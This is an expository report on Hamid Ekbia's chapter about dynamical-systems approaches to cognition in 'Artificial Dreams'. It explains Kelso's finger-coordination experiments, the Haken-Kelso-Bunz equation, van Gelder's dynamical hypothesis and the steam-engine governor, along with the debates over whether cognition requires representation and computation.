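# Hamid Ekbia on dynamical-systems approaches to cognition in "Artificial Dreams"

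## Ekbia's book and the three practices by which it judges AI

Hamid Ekbia's *Artificial Dreams* (2008) is a critical history of artificial intelligence (AI) from the standpoint of cognitive science, the study of the mind across psychology, philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and computer science. Ekbia considers what each of nine approaches to building or explaining intelligence has taught people about human thinking. The seventh is the dynamical approach, which tries to explain cognition with equations that describe how a set of quantities changes over time. Its advocates, including the neuroscientist Scott Kelso and the philosopher Tim van Gelder, contrast it with the older view that thinking is a kind of symbol manipulation, like running a computer program.

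Ekbia's chapter on dynamical-systems approaches, *Mathematical Models*, subtitled "Hume's Majestic Dream", runs from page 219 to page 247. This report's account of the chapter is based on its epigraph, its opening paragraphs and the captions of its four figures. Anything further about its argument is a reconstruction from the book's prologue and the authors Ekbia cites. The figures show a finger-wagging experiment, a diagram of that experiment beside a ball in a potential well, an automatic door with its controller, and a simple navigation robot drawn as a machine that moves between a few fixed states.

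Ekbia trained as an engineer before he turned to cognitive science. He took his doctorate at Indiana University under Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and built computer models of analogy-making, and he was teaching at Indiana when *Artificial Dreams* came out. By January 2025 he was directing the Autonomous Systems Policy Institute at Syracuse, according to Syracuse University's *AI Policy Expert Discusses Changing Regulatory Landscape* (2025). His preface credits Hofstadter with cultivating his scepticism toward unfounded claims. Ekbia also knew the dynamical school at first hand. He thanks Robert Port, Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and James Townsend, all leading dynamicists in Indiana's cognitive science program, for their different perspectives on the mind, though he does not say what those were. Port had edited a well-known collection on the dynamical approach with van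 Gelder, and Thelen and Smith had used dynamical systems to explain how infants learn to move.

### Nine dreams

Each of the nine chapters links an approach to a thinker whose hope that approach carries on. The first, *GPS*, is named after an early problem-solving program and covers Alan Turing's "Computational Dream". *Deep Blue*, on the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, is "Hobbes' Numerical Dream", after Thomas Hobbes's remark that reasoning is reckoning. Ekbia pairs *Cyborgs* with Donna Haraway. He pairs *Cyc*, about a project begun in 1984 to write a large body of knowledge into a computer by hand, with the logician George Boole, and *Coach and Chef*, about programs that solve new problems by adapting old cases, with Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Language Learning*, on networks of simple neuron-like units, is paired with the psychologist Donald Hebb. *Cog*, on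 a humanoid robot, follows Hume's chapter and is paired with the eighteenth-century materialist Julien Offray de La Mettrie. The last chapter, *Copycat*, is "Hofstadter's Romantic Dream" and covers the programme of Ekbia's own teacher.

By a "dream" Ekbia means something that "motivates inquiry, drives action, and invites commitment", and he explicitly rules out the sense of illusion or mere fantasy. Some dreams in his sense come true. According to the publisher's description, the book's goal is to separate the AI dreams that people have realized, or could realize, from those that exist only in the way people talk.

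Ekbia opens chapter 7 with a passage in which Hume proposes to march straight on the capital, human nature itself, instead of capturing a castle or village on the frontier now and then. Ekbia sees a similarly broad ambition in the dynamicists, who hope to analyze brain, body and environment with a single tool.

Ekbia does not try to decide which of the nine approaches is best. In the *Epilogue* he describes his criticism as constructive, meant to contribute to AI rather than refute it, and remarks that scientists seldom examine their own background assumptions in this way.

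### Engineering, science and discourse

Ekbia describes AI researchers as doing three things at once. As engineers, they build systems that work. As scientists, they try to explain the human mind and human behaviour. They also describe what their systems do in psychological terms taken from the science, and Ekbia counts this discourse as a practice in its own right. He calls the three practices a way of doing, a way of knowing and a way of talking.

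Many people in the field have seen no conflict between the first two practices. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1995 that AI is both science and engineering and that there is no need to distinguish them. This view rests on the principle of understanding by building. Anyone who wants to run a theory of the mind on a computer has to spell it out in full, and others can then watch it work or fail. Ekbia grants that this is appealing, because a running program gives a psychological theory an air of reality that earlier theories lacked. He notes that even Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and one of AI's fiercest critics, acknowledged a certain honesty in the method.

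But the two practices have different standards of success. An engineered system succeeds if it performs to its specification. Besides performing, people follow rules, pursue goals, and seek truth and beauty, so a theory of human behaviour has many more criteria to meet. Deep Blue's builders fully met their engineering goal when it won its match against Kasparov. But neither that win nor any further ones could settle whether Kasparov chooses his moves by anything like the machine's search through huge numbers of positions. The engineering and scientific goals can also conflict. An engineer who wants a stronger program will add whatever works, including methods that no human mind could use, while a scientist who insists on humanlike methods may have to accept a weaker program.

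Researchers fill the gap with words. Ekbia points out that they describe machines in the vocabulary of human behaviour and people as complex machines. Describing machines in mental terms is older than AI. In 1838 Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, admitted that the analogy between his machinery and the operations of the mind had almost forced him to use such terms, and that he found them convenient and meant to keep using them.

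Ekbia accepts the use of analogy but objects when it is careless, as when somebody says that a program "learns" or "plans" without saying how much of the ordinary meaning is supposed to carry over. He cites Hofstadter's view that analogies may be the core of human cognition, and he grants that researchers are often aware of what they are doing.

Ekbia also claims that discourse widens the gap it is supposed to bridge, because it adds more and more layers of humanlike language, metaphor and technical terminology. The prologue mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it, but an example shows how it might happen. Suppose a program retrieves a stored plan and swaps some of its parts. If its author reports that the program remembers an experience and adapts it, the scientific claim has grown without any change in the program, and the gap between them is wider and harder to notice. Ekbia thinks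 that in the long run this produces a field that moves through cycles of fashion, in which the mainstream absorbs each supposed revolution. This historical claim needs support from the cases in his chapters.

Ekbia thinks the mix of disciplines makes matters worse, because people from different fields understand the same words differently and talk past each other. One of the words he lists is "representation", and much of the dispute over dynamical models depends on what it means.

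### How Ekbia tests a project

Ekbia says his method follows that of Philip Agre, who built AI systems in the 1980s and later examined the assumptions behind such work. Agre wrote of a "critical technical practice". Ekbia calls his own version a technical-critical practice, meaning criticism that deals with a system's formal and technical content as well as its concepts. He had drawn on science studies, the study of how scientists work and reach agreement, but sometimes found it too distant from the technical issues central to AI.

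Ekbia therefore does not treat bugs as signs of failure, since all technical work has them. He looks at whether researchers examine the assumption that produced a bug or look for a quick fix. He also looks at whether they begin with a small domain they understand well or leap from a raw intuition to a complicated system, and whether they keep to their stated principles or drop them along the way.

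From this Ekbia derives his main test, that a project's importance depends less on its size, scope or sophistication than on the match between what it does, what it signifies, and what its makers claim about both. A modest program whose author describes it accurately may be more promising than a grand one with a hidden gap between what its makers claim and what it does.

The test is better at detecting exaggeration than at deciding whether a theory of the mind is correct. A researcher can pass it simply by claiming less, and a bold theory that fails it may still be true. This limit matters for the dynamical approach, whose advocates make very large claims about what cognition is.

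Ekbia uses two further terms to describe AI's effect on its audience. The first, the generalized Eliza effect, is the often exaggerated power of AI artifacts to delude a casual observer. It extends the Eliza effect, named after a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by asking questions in response to whatever the user typed. As Western University's *Falling for AI* recounts, it entranced his colleagues and friends, even those who knew how it worked. Ekbia finds the same effect far beyond conversation, in programs that supposedly visit a zoo, follow a football game, cook or compose a mazurka.

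The attribution fallacy is the other side of this, and concerns what people do rather than what the artifact does to them. Ekbia defines it as people's readiness to uncritically accept the suggestion that a program is dealing with real-world situations. His example is a program that supposedly explains why a shuttle launch failed. Readers assume the program understands the event roughly as they do, with all they know about rockets and launches, but it may contain little more than a few variables with suggestive names. Replacing those names with arbitrary codes would not change how the program runs, but it would make the program seem much less knowledgeable about shuttles.

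Ekbia puts most of the blame on researchers. They could warn readers how small the program's world is, but few do. Some have too much invested in their projects. Like other people, they also fall for the effect to some degree, and they work under the opposing pressures of science and engineering. Ekbia sometimes studies old or minor systems because the effect is easier to see in them, so his examples are not always the best that AI had to offer, even by 2008 standards.

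### Representation, computation and the complaints against them

Dynamicists have largely defined their approach by rejecting representational AI, which explains or produces intelligence by computation over representations. A representation is an internal state that stands for something else and that the system uses in that role. In a chess program, a number in memory may stand for a knight on a certain square. It counts as a representation because the program uses it to calculate where the knight can go. Computation is the step-by-step transformation of discrete states according to rules, as when the program changes the number to record a move.

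Critics have long complained that the symbols in such a system have no meaning of their own. In the chess program, the programmer and the user connect the number with the knight, but the machine would process its numbers in the same way if they stood for something else. The philosopher John Searle, whom Ekbia describes as persistently dismissive of a major strand of AI, holds that the signs AI systems manipulate have no meaning. In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad named a related difficulty the symbol grounding problem. If symbols are explained only by other symbols, nothing connects them to the world. Ekbia lists Harnad's article in his bibliography, but the bibliography covers the whole book, so the listing does not show that he uses the article in chapter 7.

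Time is a second point of contention. The dynamicists want to study cognition as a process that unfolds in time, which Ekbia calls a key intuition behind their approach. A program fixes the order of its steps but usually not their duration, and it gives the same answer on a slow computer as on a fast one. But someone catching a ball will miss if the right movement comes half a second late.

Traditional AI also neglected the body and its surroundings. Dreyfus described human experience as a set of skills for getting around in the world, whereas in traditional AI the mind was an isolated manipulator of symbols. In the chapter on the robot Cog, Ekbia sums up the classical view of cognition in four words he takes from Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who taught him. On that view, cognition is abstract (the body is irrelevant to it), individual (it takes place in a solitary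 mind), rational (reasoning is the model for all of it) and detached (it goes on apart from perception and action).

These complaints are separable. A robot with a body can still compute over representations, and a program can keep strict time. Someone who accepts all three complaints has reason to look for a different kind of theory, but not yet to think it must do without representation or computation.

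### States, attractors and control parameters

The dynamicists took their alternative from mathematics and physics. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change together over time according to a rule, usually a differential equation, which gives the rate of change at each moment. A pendulum is a familiar case. Picture a weight on a stiff rod, with some friction at the pivot. Two numbers describe it fully at any instant: the angle θ between the rod and the vertical, and the speed ω at which that angle is changing. Together they are the state of the system. Two equations govern how the state changes:

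dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ − bω

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length of the rod and b is the strength of the friction. The first equation defines ω. In the second, the term with sin θ is gravity pulling the weight back toward the bottom, and the term with b is friction slowing it down. The equations determine every later state from the current one. The pendulum passes smoothly through its states instead of jumping from one to the next as a chess program does.

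A pendulum released from 30 degrees or from 50 swings for a while and ends up hanging still. That resting state is an attractor, a state or pattern toward which a dynamical system settles from nearby starting points. The pendulum could in principle also stand still balanced exactly upright, but that state is not an attractor because the slightest nudge would bring the pendulum down.

Now add a motor that twists the pivot with a steady torque (turning force). Let u be the strength of this torque, measured as a fraction of the greatest torque that gravity can exert on the pendulum, which it exerts when the rod is horizontal. The second equation becomes:

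dω/dt = (g/L)(u − sin θ) − bω

The pendulum can rest only where the motor and gravity balance, which is where sin θ = u. If u is 0.5, it settles at 30 degrees, and if u is 0.87, at about 60 degrees. As u approaches 1, the resting angle approaches 90 degrees. Above 1, no angle satisfies the equation, because a sine is never greater than 1, so the resting attractor no longer exists. The pendulum goes over the top, keeps turning, and soon settles into a regular rotation. This rotation is also an attractor, but it is a pattern of movement rather than a position.

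The quantity u is a control parameter, which means that changing it gradually can make an attractor appear or vanish. Over most of its range, a small increase in u shifts the resting angle slightly. At one particular value, a small increase changes the kind of behaviour from rest to rotation, even though u is only the strength of a twist and contains no description of the rotation.

The second figure in chapter 7 shows another way to picture an attractor, as a ball in a potential well, which is a dip in an imaginary landscape. The ball stands for the state of the system, and it rolls to the bottom of the dip and stays there. Changing a control parameter reshapes the landscape. The dip can grow shallower until it disappears, and the ball then rolls to the next one.

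## What Kelso and van Gelder proposed

Ekbia opens his chapter by saying that dynamicists hope to find a single tool for brain, body and environment, and to study cognition as it unfolds in time. For the first hope, he quotes Kelso, who wanted "a common vocabulary and theoretical framework" for mental, brain and behavioural events. In Kelso's best-known experiment, which Ekbia illustrates in two of the chapter's four figures, people move their two index fingers at a steadily increasing pace.

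### The finger-wagging experiment

Kelso got the idea from the way a pony changes abruptly from a trot to a gallop as it speeds up. Kelso (2021), in *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination*, recalls wondering whether this was the biological equivalent of a phase transition, such as melting or freezing. To find out, he asked people to move both index fingers back and forth rhythmically and then speed up.

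At a slow pace people can do this comfortably in two ways. In synchronous movement, which researchers call in-phase, both fingers bend and straighten together. In alternating movement, or anti-phase, one finger bends while the other straightens, so they swing in parallel like windscreen wipers. People who began with synchronous movement could keep it up from slow to fast, but those who began with alternating movement found their fingers suddenly falling into synchrony at a critical pace. Kelso (2025) stresses in *The motionable mind* that the fingers did not switch back when the pace came down again, even though people can alternate without trouble at slow speeds.

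Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026) recently repeated the experiment in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*. They started a metronome at 1 hertz, or one full cycle of movement per second, and raised it by 0.25 hertz every 16 cycles, after a slightly longer first step, until it reached 3 hertz about 85 seconds later. Of the eight people whose data they analysed, five switched from alternating to synchronous movement, at paces between 1.5 and 2.25 hertz. The other three were still alternating at 3 hertz.

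The metronome sets only the pace and contains no instruction to switch between the two patterns, so the pace is a control parameter, like the strength of the motor's twist on the pendulum.

### The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model

Kelso took his mathematics from the work of Hermann Haken, a physicist who had helped develop the theory of the laser and then studied how ordered patterns form in other systems with many parts. In *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements* (1985), Haken, Kelso and Bunz compared the switch between patterns of finger movement to gait shifts in animals and to the appearance of new patterns in physical systems.

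Their model leaves out the muscles and nerves and describes the two fingers with a single number. This is the relative phase φ, the difference between the points that the two fingers have reached in their cycles. When the fingers move synchronously, φ is 0. When they alternate, they are half a cycle apart and φ is π radians, or 180 degrees. The rule for how φ changes is:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

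Here a and b are positive numbers. The term with a always pushes φ toward 0, which is synchrony, and the term with b pushes φ toward 0 or π, whichever is nearer. Alternating movement could never last with the a term alone, but it can with the b term added, if b is large enough compared with a. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, describe this as the minimal dynamical system for relative phase that fits the observations.

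To find out how large b must be, it helps to go back to the picture of a ball in a landscape. The height of the landscape at each value of φ is:

V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

The slope of this curve, with its sign reversed, is the right-hand side of the first equation, so φ always moves downhill. The ground is level at φ = 0 and at φ = π, but a level spot can be the bottom of a well or the top of a hill. The curvature, which is the second derivative of V, decides which:

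d²V/dφ² = a cos φ + 4b cos 2φ

At φ = 0 the curvature is a + 4b, which is always positive, so synchronous movement always sits in a well. At φ = π the curvature is 4b − a, so alternating movement is stable exactly when 4b is greater than a.

Suppose that a is 1. If b is also 1, the curvature at φ = π is 3, and a ball placed there stays there. If b is 0.2, the curvature is −0.2, and the ball is on a hilltop, where the slightest nudge will make it roll away. The curvature changes sign at b = 0.25. In the model, a faster pace means a smaller ratio of b to a, so speeding up the fingers lowers b from 1 toward 0.2. As b falls, the well at π gets shallower, from 1.125 units deep at b = 1 to less than 0.02 units at b = 0.3. Once the well has gone, the ball rolls down to φ = 0 and the fingers move together.

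When the pace drops again, b rises past 0.25 and the well at π reappears. But the ball is already at the bottom of the other, deeper well, and nothing lifts it out, so the fingers do not switch back. Physicists call such dependence on a system's past hysteresis.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz also derived their equation from a model of the individual fingers, which offers an explanation of why a faster pace should lower b relative to a. In Fuchs and Kelso's account of the model, each finger is an oscillator that returns to its usual swing after a disturbance, and each affects the other through a coupling term. The value of b is proportional to the square of the size of the swings. People make smaller swings when they move faster, so b falls and a rises. Fuchs and Kelso acknowledge that several different coupling terms would give the right result and that none of them is very intuitive. The derivation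 shows that two coupled oscillators can produce the observed pattern, but it does not establish how the nervous system links the fingers.

### Testing the model

As Fuchs and Kelso remark, a model that only reproduces the facts it was built to fit is not worth much. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model also predicts what happens before the switch, although nobody built those predictions into it.

If something knocks the fingers slightly out of alternation, φ differs from π by a small amount x. Close to π the equation reduces to dx/dt = −(4b − a)x, so the disturbance decays exponentially at the rate 4b − a. With a = 1, it shrinks to about 37% of its original size in a third of a time unit when b is 1, in one unit when b is 0.5, and in five units when b is 0.3. Recovery should therefore become much slower as the pace approaches the critical value.

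Fluctuations should also grow. Human movement is never perfectly regular, and random jostling moves a ball further in a shallow well than in a deep one. If the fluctuations are small, their typical size is proportional to 1/√(4b − a), so they should be nearly four times as large at b = 0.3 as at b = 1. A big enough fluctuation can throw the ball over the rim while the well still exists.

These predictions set the model apart from its main rival, the idea that the brain stores movements as motor programs and runs them much as a computer does. Fuchs and Kelso compare the switch in that account to a gear change in an automatic transmission, with one program replacing another once the pace passes some limit. A theorist could add growing wobble and slow recovery to such an account, but the account itself does not predict them.

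Experimenters looked for both signs by disturbing people's movements at different paces and timing the recovery, and by measuring how widely the relative phase varied from cycle to cycle. According to Fuchs and Kelso, recovery slowed and fluctuations grew before the switch, in close agreement with the theory. Schöner, Haken and Kelso (1986), in *A stochastic theory of phase transitions in human hand movement*, added random noise to the equation and found "remarkably good agreement" with experiments that Kelso and Scholz had reported the year before. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, also list increased fluctuations among the predicted effects that accompanied the switch. Kelso co-wrote all these reports, so they are not independent assessments, but the predictions were quantitative and the data could have contradicted them.

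Researchers have since extended the model to pairs of limbs with different natural rhythms, such as an arm and a leg. This requires one more constant, δω, which stands for the difference between the two rhythms:

dφ/dt = δω − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The limbs should then settle slightly out of step. If a and b are both 1 and δω is 0.3, synchronous movement shifts by about 3 degrees and alternating movement by about 6, because the well for alternating movement is shallower. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments support the predicted effects of such mismatches. They add that the theory also holds for two people who move while watching each other. This is the best evidence for a common framework, since the two people share no muscles or nerves and are linked only by what they see. There is a separate dispute about whether an equation that fits so many cases explains them or only describes them.

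The model's equation leaves out one important influence, the participant's intention. Kelso told his participants not to intervene if they felt the pattern begin to change, so the switch is spontaneous only in people who are willing to let it happen. Dechaux and colleagues asked their participants to let go in some trials and to hold on to the alternating pattern in others. Of the five people who switched in the "let go" trials, three managed to alternate to the end when they tried to hold on, and the other two delayed the switch, in one case from 1.5 to 2.5 hertz. Their fluctuations were much larger when they held on. The study is small, and everybody did the "let go" trials first, because people in a pilot study who had begun by holding on found it very hard to let go afterwards.

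Dechaux and colleagues had to modify the model to accommodate this result. Kelso now suspects that the fluctuations, which the standard version treats as random noise, partly reflect what people intend, and he says that the equation does not contain the instructions. This omission is minor in a theory of finger movements, but a theory of the mind would also have to account for how a person understands a spoken request and acts on it.

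### Van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis

Van Gelder had earlier offered the steam-engine governor as an alternative to the computer as a model of the mind. He wanted to state what work like Kelso's implied about cognition in general, and in 1998 he put forward the dynamical hypothesis, with the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. The rival hypothesis, that they are digital computers, had in his view dominated cognitive science for some 40 years. He traced the rivalry to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Hobbes had modeled thought on calculation, while Hume hoped to do for the mind what Newton had done for matter, with ideas attracting one another by similarity as bodies do by mass. Ekbia's chapter titles follow the same division.

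The slogan contains a claim about what cognitive agents are and a claim about how to study them. Van Gelder meant that every kind of cognitive performance consists of changes in some set of quantities, which belong to the person and sometimes partly to the surroundings. He did not mean that a person is literally a set of variables. The set may be quite different for coordinating two fingers than for making a decision. The quantities belong to the highest level of organization that matters for explaining the performance, as relative phase does in Kelso's experiment, so they need not be microscopic ones such as the firing rates of neurons.

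That last condition keeps the hypothesis from being trivial. Critics could object that everything is a dynamical system at some level, including a laptop, whose circuits obey differential equations. Van Gelder replied that when a laptop calculates someone's taxes, the relevant process is the manipulation of symbols, which the changing voltages only implement. According to the dynamical hypothesis, human cognition has no such symbolic layer. The hypothesis covers only people and other animals, and van Gelder took no position on whether a digital computer could think. The approach Ekbia calls "Dynamical AI" therefore rests on a hypothesis about natural minds.

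Van Gelder also used quantity to distinguish dynamical systems from digital computers. A system is dynamical to the extent that distances between its states make a systematic difference to its behaviour. A pendulum at 30 degrees, for example, will move in nearly the same way as one at 31 degrees. A chess program, by contrast, could code a knight and a bishop as 3 and 4 or as 3 and 900 and play the same game, as long as it could tell them apart. Distances in time make no difference to a digital computation either. Van Gelder remarked that one could label the steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, with names from the New York telephone directory instead of numbers.

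Systems can meet the criterion to different degrees. In some, only the distances between states matter. In others, such as the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, the amount of change also depends on how much time has passed, so we can speak of rates. The pendulum meets the criterion to a still higher degree, because friction makes the change in its speed depend on its current speed.

Van Gelder thought that cognitive scientists should write equations for a performance, compare the equations' behaviour with data, and think about the results geometrically, in terms of attractors and paths between them. He also wanted them to ask when things happen, as well as in what order, and to treat cognition as ongoing, unlike a conventional program, which takes an input, produces an output and stops. Dynamicists use computers only to calculate what their equations imply, as astronomers do for the orbits of planets,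 whereas in representational AI the running program is itself supposed to work like the mind. Understanding by building therefore plays a much smaller role in van Gelder's programme.

Van Gelder's arguments for the hypothesis address both of the hopes in Ekbia's opening. Cognition happens in real time and often requires the right timing to succeed, so mathematics designed to describe change over time is a natural choice. Cognition also depends on a nervous system, a body and an environment. If the best descriptions of all three turn out to be dynamical, a dynamical description of cognition will be easier to connect to them. He added that nobody designs or maintains the intricate organization of a mind, and that dynamical systems theory is the leading account of how order can arise without a designer.

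These arguments do not prove the hypothesis, and van Gelder did not claim that they did. The second argument depends on its conditional premise, and a good fit with the body would not rule out a layer of computation in between. He admitted that the success of dynamics elsewhere in science carries little weight by itself, that the case was weak for many aspects of cognition, and that only long empirical work could decide how much of the hypothesis was true.

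### From moving to choosing

Wagging one's fingers is not what most people mean by thinking, so it matters a great deal whether the approach can explain more than movement. Van Gelder's other main example was decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend developed in *Decision Field Theory* (1993) to explain how people choose under uncertainty. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) describes a model in which the strength of preference for each option rises and falls as a person deliberates. Someone choosing a health plan may think about cost at one moment and quality the next, and each plan gains or loses ground depending on how it compares with the others on the attribute being considered. The equation is P(t + h) = S P(t) + V(t + h), where P lists the preferences, V lists the momentary gains and losses, h is a small step of time, and S determines how far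 earlier preferences persist and how the options compete. The person takes the first option to cross a threshold. In one worked example, option A is strong on the attribute that gets more attention and option C on the other. A wins 58% of the time with a low threshold and 69% with a higher one, which takes about six times as long to reach. If a near-copy of A is added, C becomes the most frequent choice at the low threshold, because A and its copy gain at the same moments and split the wins, but A leads again at the higher one. People's choices do shift in this way when new options appear, and theories that give each option a fixed value cannot account for it. The model thus makes time matter to decisions as well as to movement. But Kelso could measure relative phase directly from the fingers, whereas researchers have to infer strengths of preference from what people choose and how long they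 take.

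## Whether dynamical models avoid representation and computation

Dynamicists have often presented their models as a replacement for the view of the mind as a computer. In his prologue, Ekbia treats this as one of the all-or-nothing claims he finds throughout the history of AI, which take the form "intelligence is nothing but X" or "intelligence has nothing to do with Y". He tabulates these claims for eight approaches. For programs that adapt old cases, X is reminiscence and Y is logic. For the dynamical approach, X is continuous state change and Y is discrete computation or representation.

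Ekbia concludes that none of the dichotomies in the table holds up in the real world. He compares the approaches to European anarchism around 1900. Anarchist assassinations did little to change the social order, and most of the movement's followers later joined a more traditional political camp. Ekbia doesn't argue separately about the dynamical entry in the prologue, and in the opening of chapter 7 he describes the dynamicists' hopes without yet judging this dichotomy. Whether he is right about the dynamicists depends on the models themselves and on a debate that peaked around 1998. His bibliography lists several contributions to that debate.

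The entry fits the dynamicists' slogans better than van Gelder's considered view. In 1995 he described cognition as the behaviour of a noncomputational dynamical system. By 1998 he accepted that a dynamical system can compute and that its quantities can change in discrete steps. He also accepted that most dynamical models of cognition contain representations, but he still denied that people are digital computers.

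### A door with two states

The automatic door and the navigation robot in Ekbia's figures are finite-state automata, machines that are always in one of a fixed number of states and jump between them according to a table. These examples suggest that Ekbia compares this kind of state with the kind in a differential equation, though the captions contain no explicit comparison.

The door is a standard textbook example. It has a pad in front, where people walk up, and a pad behind, where they step off, and it swings open toward the rear. The controller has two states, OPEN and CLOSED, and the pads give it one of four inputs. In the usual textbook version, its next state is:

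| Current state | Nobody on either pad | Front pad only | Rear pad only | Both pads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSED | CLOSED | OPEN | CLOSED | CLOSED |
| OPEN | CLOSED | OPEN | OPEN | OPEN |

When someone steps on the front pad, the controller switches to OPEN. It stays there while the person crosses to the rear pad, and returns to CLOSED once both pads are clear. If someone is standing behind the closed door, it will not open for a person in front, because it would hit the person behind. If only the rear pad is occupied, the door stays as it is, open or closed. What happens next therefore depends on the controller's current state as well as the input, and that state is its entire memory of the past.

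A pendulum's state also sums up everything in its past that matters, but it consists of quantities that vary smoothly. The controller has no state between OPEN and CLOSED, and its table leaves out how long anything takes. The door itself has to pass through every angle in between. The table is enough to decide when the door should open, but an engineer who wanted to stop it from slamming would need a differential equation.

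Some critics challenged the distinction between dynamical systems and digital computers. Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn pointed out that one can define the distance between two states of any digital computer as the smallest number of steps from one to the other. The computer's behaviour then depends on distances, as van Gelder required of a dynamical system. Van Gelder tightened his definition in response, requiring that the distances be measurable before anyone knows how the system behaves, as angles are.

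One could also put Kelso's finger experiment in a table, with ALTERNATING and SYNCHRONOUS as the states and a slow or fast pace as the input. Alternating fingers keep alternating at a slow pace and become synchronous at a fast one, while synchronous fingers stay synchronous at either pace. The table gets the order of events right, including the failure to switch back when the pace slows. But it leaves out the slower recovery and larger fluctuations before the switch, which the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model correctly predicted. For finger movements, at least, the table summarizes what the equation describes better.

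### Whether thinking requires discrete packets

In a 1998 commentary, which Ekbia lists under the title *All information processing entails computation*, Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman were willing to let dynamicists explain finger-wagging but argued that thinking is different. They claimed that all thinking involves matching and comparing information, that any such process needs its information in discrete packets, and that a process that works on discrete packets is probably a computation.

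Dietrich and Markman drew support from genetics. Many biologists in Darwin's day supposed that the traits of two parents blend in their offspring like paint. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that blending would soon make a population uniform, leaving natural selection nothing to act on. Mendel's theory of discrete hereditary factors, now called genes, solved the problem, because a gene can pass through many generations without dilution. Dietrich and Markman thought that this lesson applied to information in general. They also thought that dynamics and computation were compatible, with dynamics describing some peripheral sensory and motor processes and the neural machinery that underlies thought.

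Van Gelder replied that the argument fails at the claim about packets. A pair of scales can compare two slightly different weights without dividing weight into packets. If genes have to be discrete, that probably has to do with their role. He also cited a dynamical model of how people sort speech sounds into categories, in which small continuous changes are critical.

The scales do show that not every comparison needs discrete packets. But the genetic analogy still has some merit when a result must stay accurate over many steps. Small errors can build up in a chain of continuous operations, whereas a digital machine can restore each value to an exact 0 or 1 along the way.

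A system that Jordan Pollack described in 1991 illustrates the difficulty. It checks whether a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's, a task that resembles keeping track of nested clauses in a sentence. It stores a single number, which starts at 1. Each a halves the number and each b doubles it, so three a's bring it down to 1/8 and three b's bring it back to 1. This dynamical system computes without a stack of stored symbols. But the number is about 0.00098 after ten a's and 0.00049 after eleven, so an error of a few ten-thousandths is enough to confuse the two counts.

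Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps took this as a reason to doubt that such systems could model cognition. Van Gelder answered that people are unreliable too, and that the errors of dynamical models may resemble theirs. This reply is reasonable for nested sentences, which people do lose track of, but less convincing for arithmetic, where a careful person can get an exact answer after many steps. Van Gelder conceded that if mental arithmetic is symbol manipulation inside the head, it is an exception to his hypothesis. But he warned against inferring that it is from how it feels, since imagining the Eiffel Tower does not put a picture of it in anyone's head.

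### What a simulation settles

Dynamicists usually run their models on digital computers, which may look like a concession that cognition is computation. To simulate the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, for example, a program calculates how fast the relative phase of two fingers is changing, multiplies this rate by a small time step and adds the result to the phase. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and a step of 0.01, a phase of 3 radians becomes about 2.9997. Over thousands of such steps, the simulated fingers go from near-alternation to synchrony.

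The program does arithmetic, but the fingers and the brain need not, just as planets do not calculate their own orbits. As van Gelder argued, someone can compute a process that is not itself a computation.

The philosopher James Garson saw a harder problem in finding evidence that an equation is a better account of a person than the program that simulates it, when both match the person's behaviour equally well. He thought researchers would have to look at how the brain implements the process and whether symbols play any causal part in it. Van Gelder thought ordinary grounds such as simplicity could also settle the question. They probably can for finger movements, because the program's time step and its rounding of numbers correspond to nothing known in the hands or the nervous system, but the choice is much less clear for reasoning.

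A successful dynamical simulation of a system is not evidence that the system does not compute. Differential equations for the circuits of van Gelder's tax-calculating laptop could in principle also give the right tax bill, even though the laptop manipulates symbols. Whether a person computes therefore remains open.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher, asked which quantities and equations could account for how van Gelder wrote his own article. Van Gelder admitted that this was hard to say, but replied that people had failed dismally to program digital computers to do even simpler tasks. That reply is now out of date, because by 2026 language models running on digital computers could write long articles and prove difficult theorems.

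These models have features of both sides, however. Nobody writes their rules of grammar or reasoning by hand. They turn text into long lists of numbers, and the distances between those numbers affect the output, so they are dynamical to some degree by van Gelder's criterion. But they produce text in discrete pieces, and the speed of the computer does not change the result. Their success shows that digital machines can do this kind of work, but not that people do it in the same way.

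### The governor of a steam engine

Van Gelder's best-known argument about representation concerns the governor that James Watt adapted for steam engines in the 1780s. A factory needs its engine to turn at a steady speed, but the steam pressure varies, and the load changes whenever a worker connects or disconnects a machine. Something has to close the throttle valve a little when the engine speeds up and open it when the engine slows down.

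A computational device could control the engine by measuring its speed and comparing it with the desired speed. If the two differ, the device measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. Its measurements are representations, and it computes over them.

In Watt's governor, the engine turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward. The arms are connected to the valve, so as they rise they close it and let in less steam. The engine then slows down, the arms drop, and the valve opens again. There is no cycle of measuring, calculating and adjusting, because all the parts move and affect one another at the same time.

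The angle θ between the arms and the spindle obeys the equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/L) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gear ratio, so that nω is the speed of the spindle, L is the length of the arms and r is the strength of the friction. The first term on the right represents the outward push on the balls, and the others represent gravity and friction. At a constant speed, the arms come to rest where cos θ = g/(L(nω)²), provided the spindle turns fast enough to lift them. Half-metre arms settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns at 50 revolutions per minute, and at about 60 degrees when it turns at 60 revolutions per minute. The engine's speed depends in turn on θ, because the arms move the valve. Dynamicists call this mutual influence coupling.

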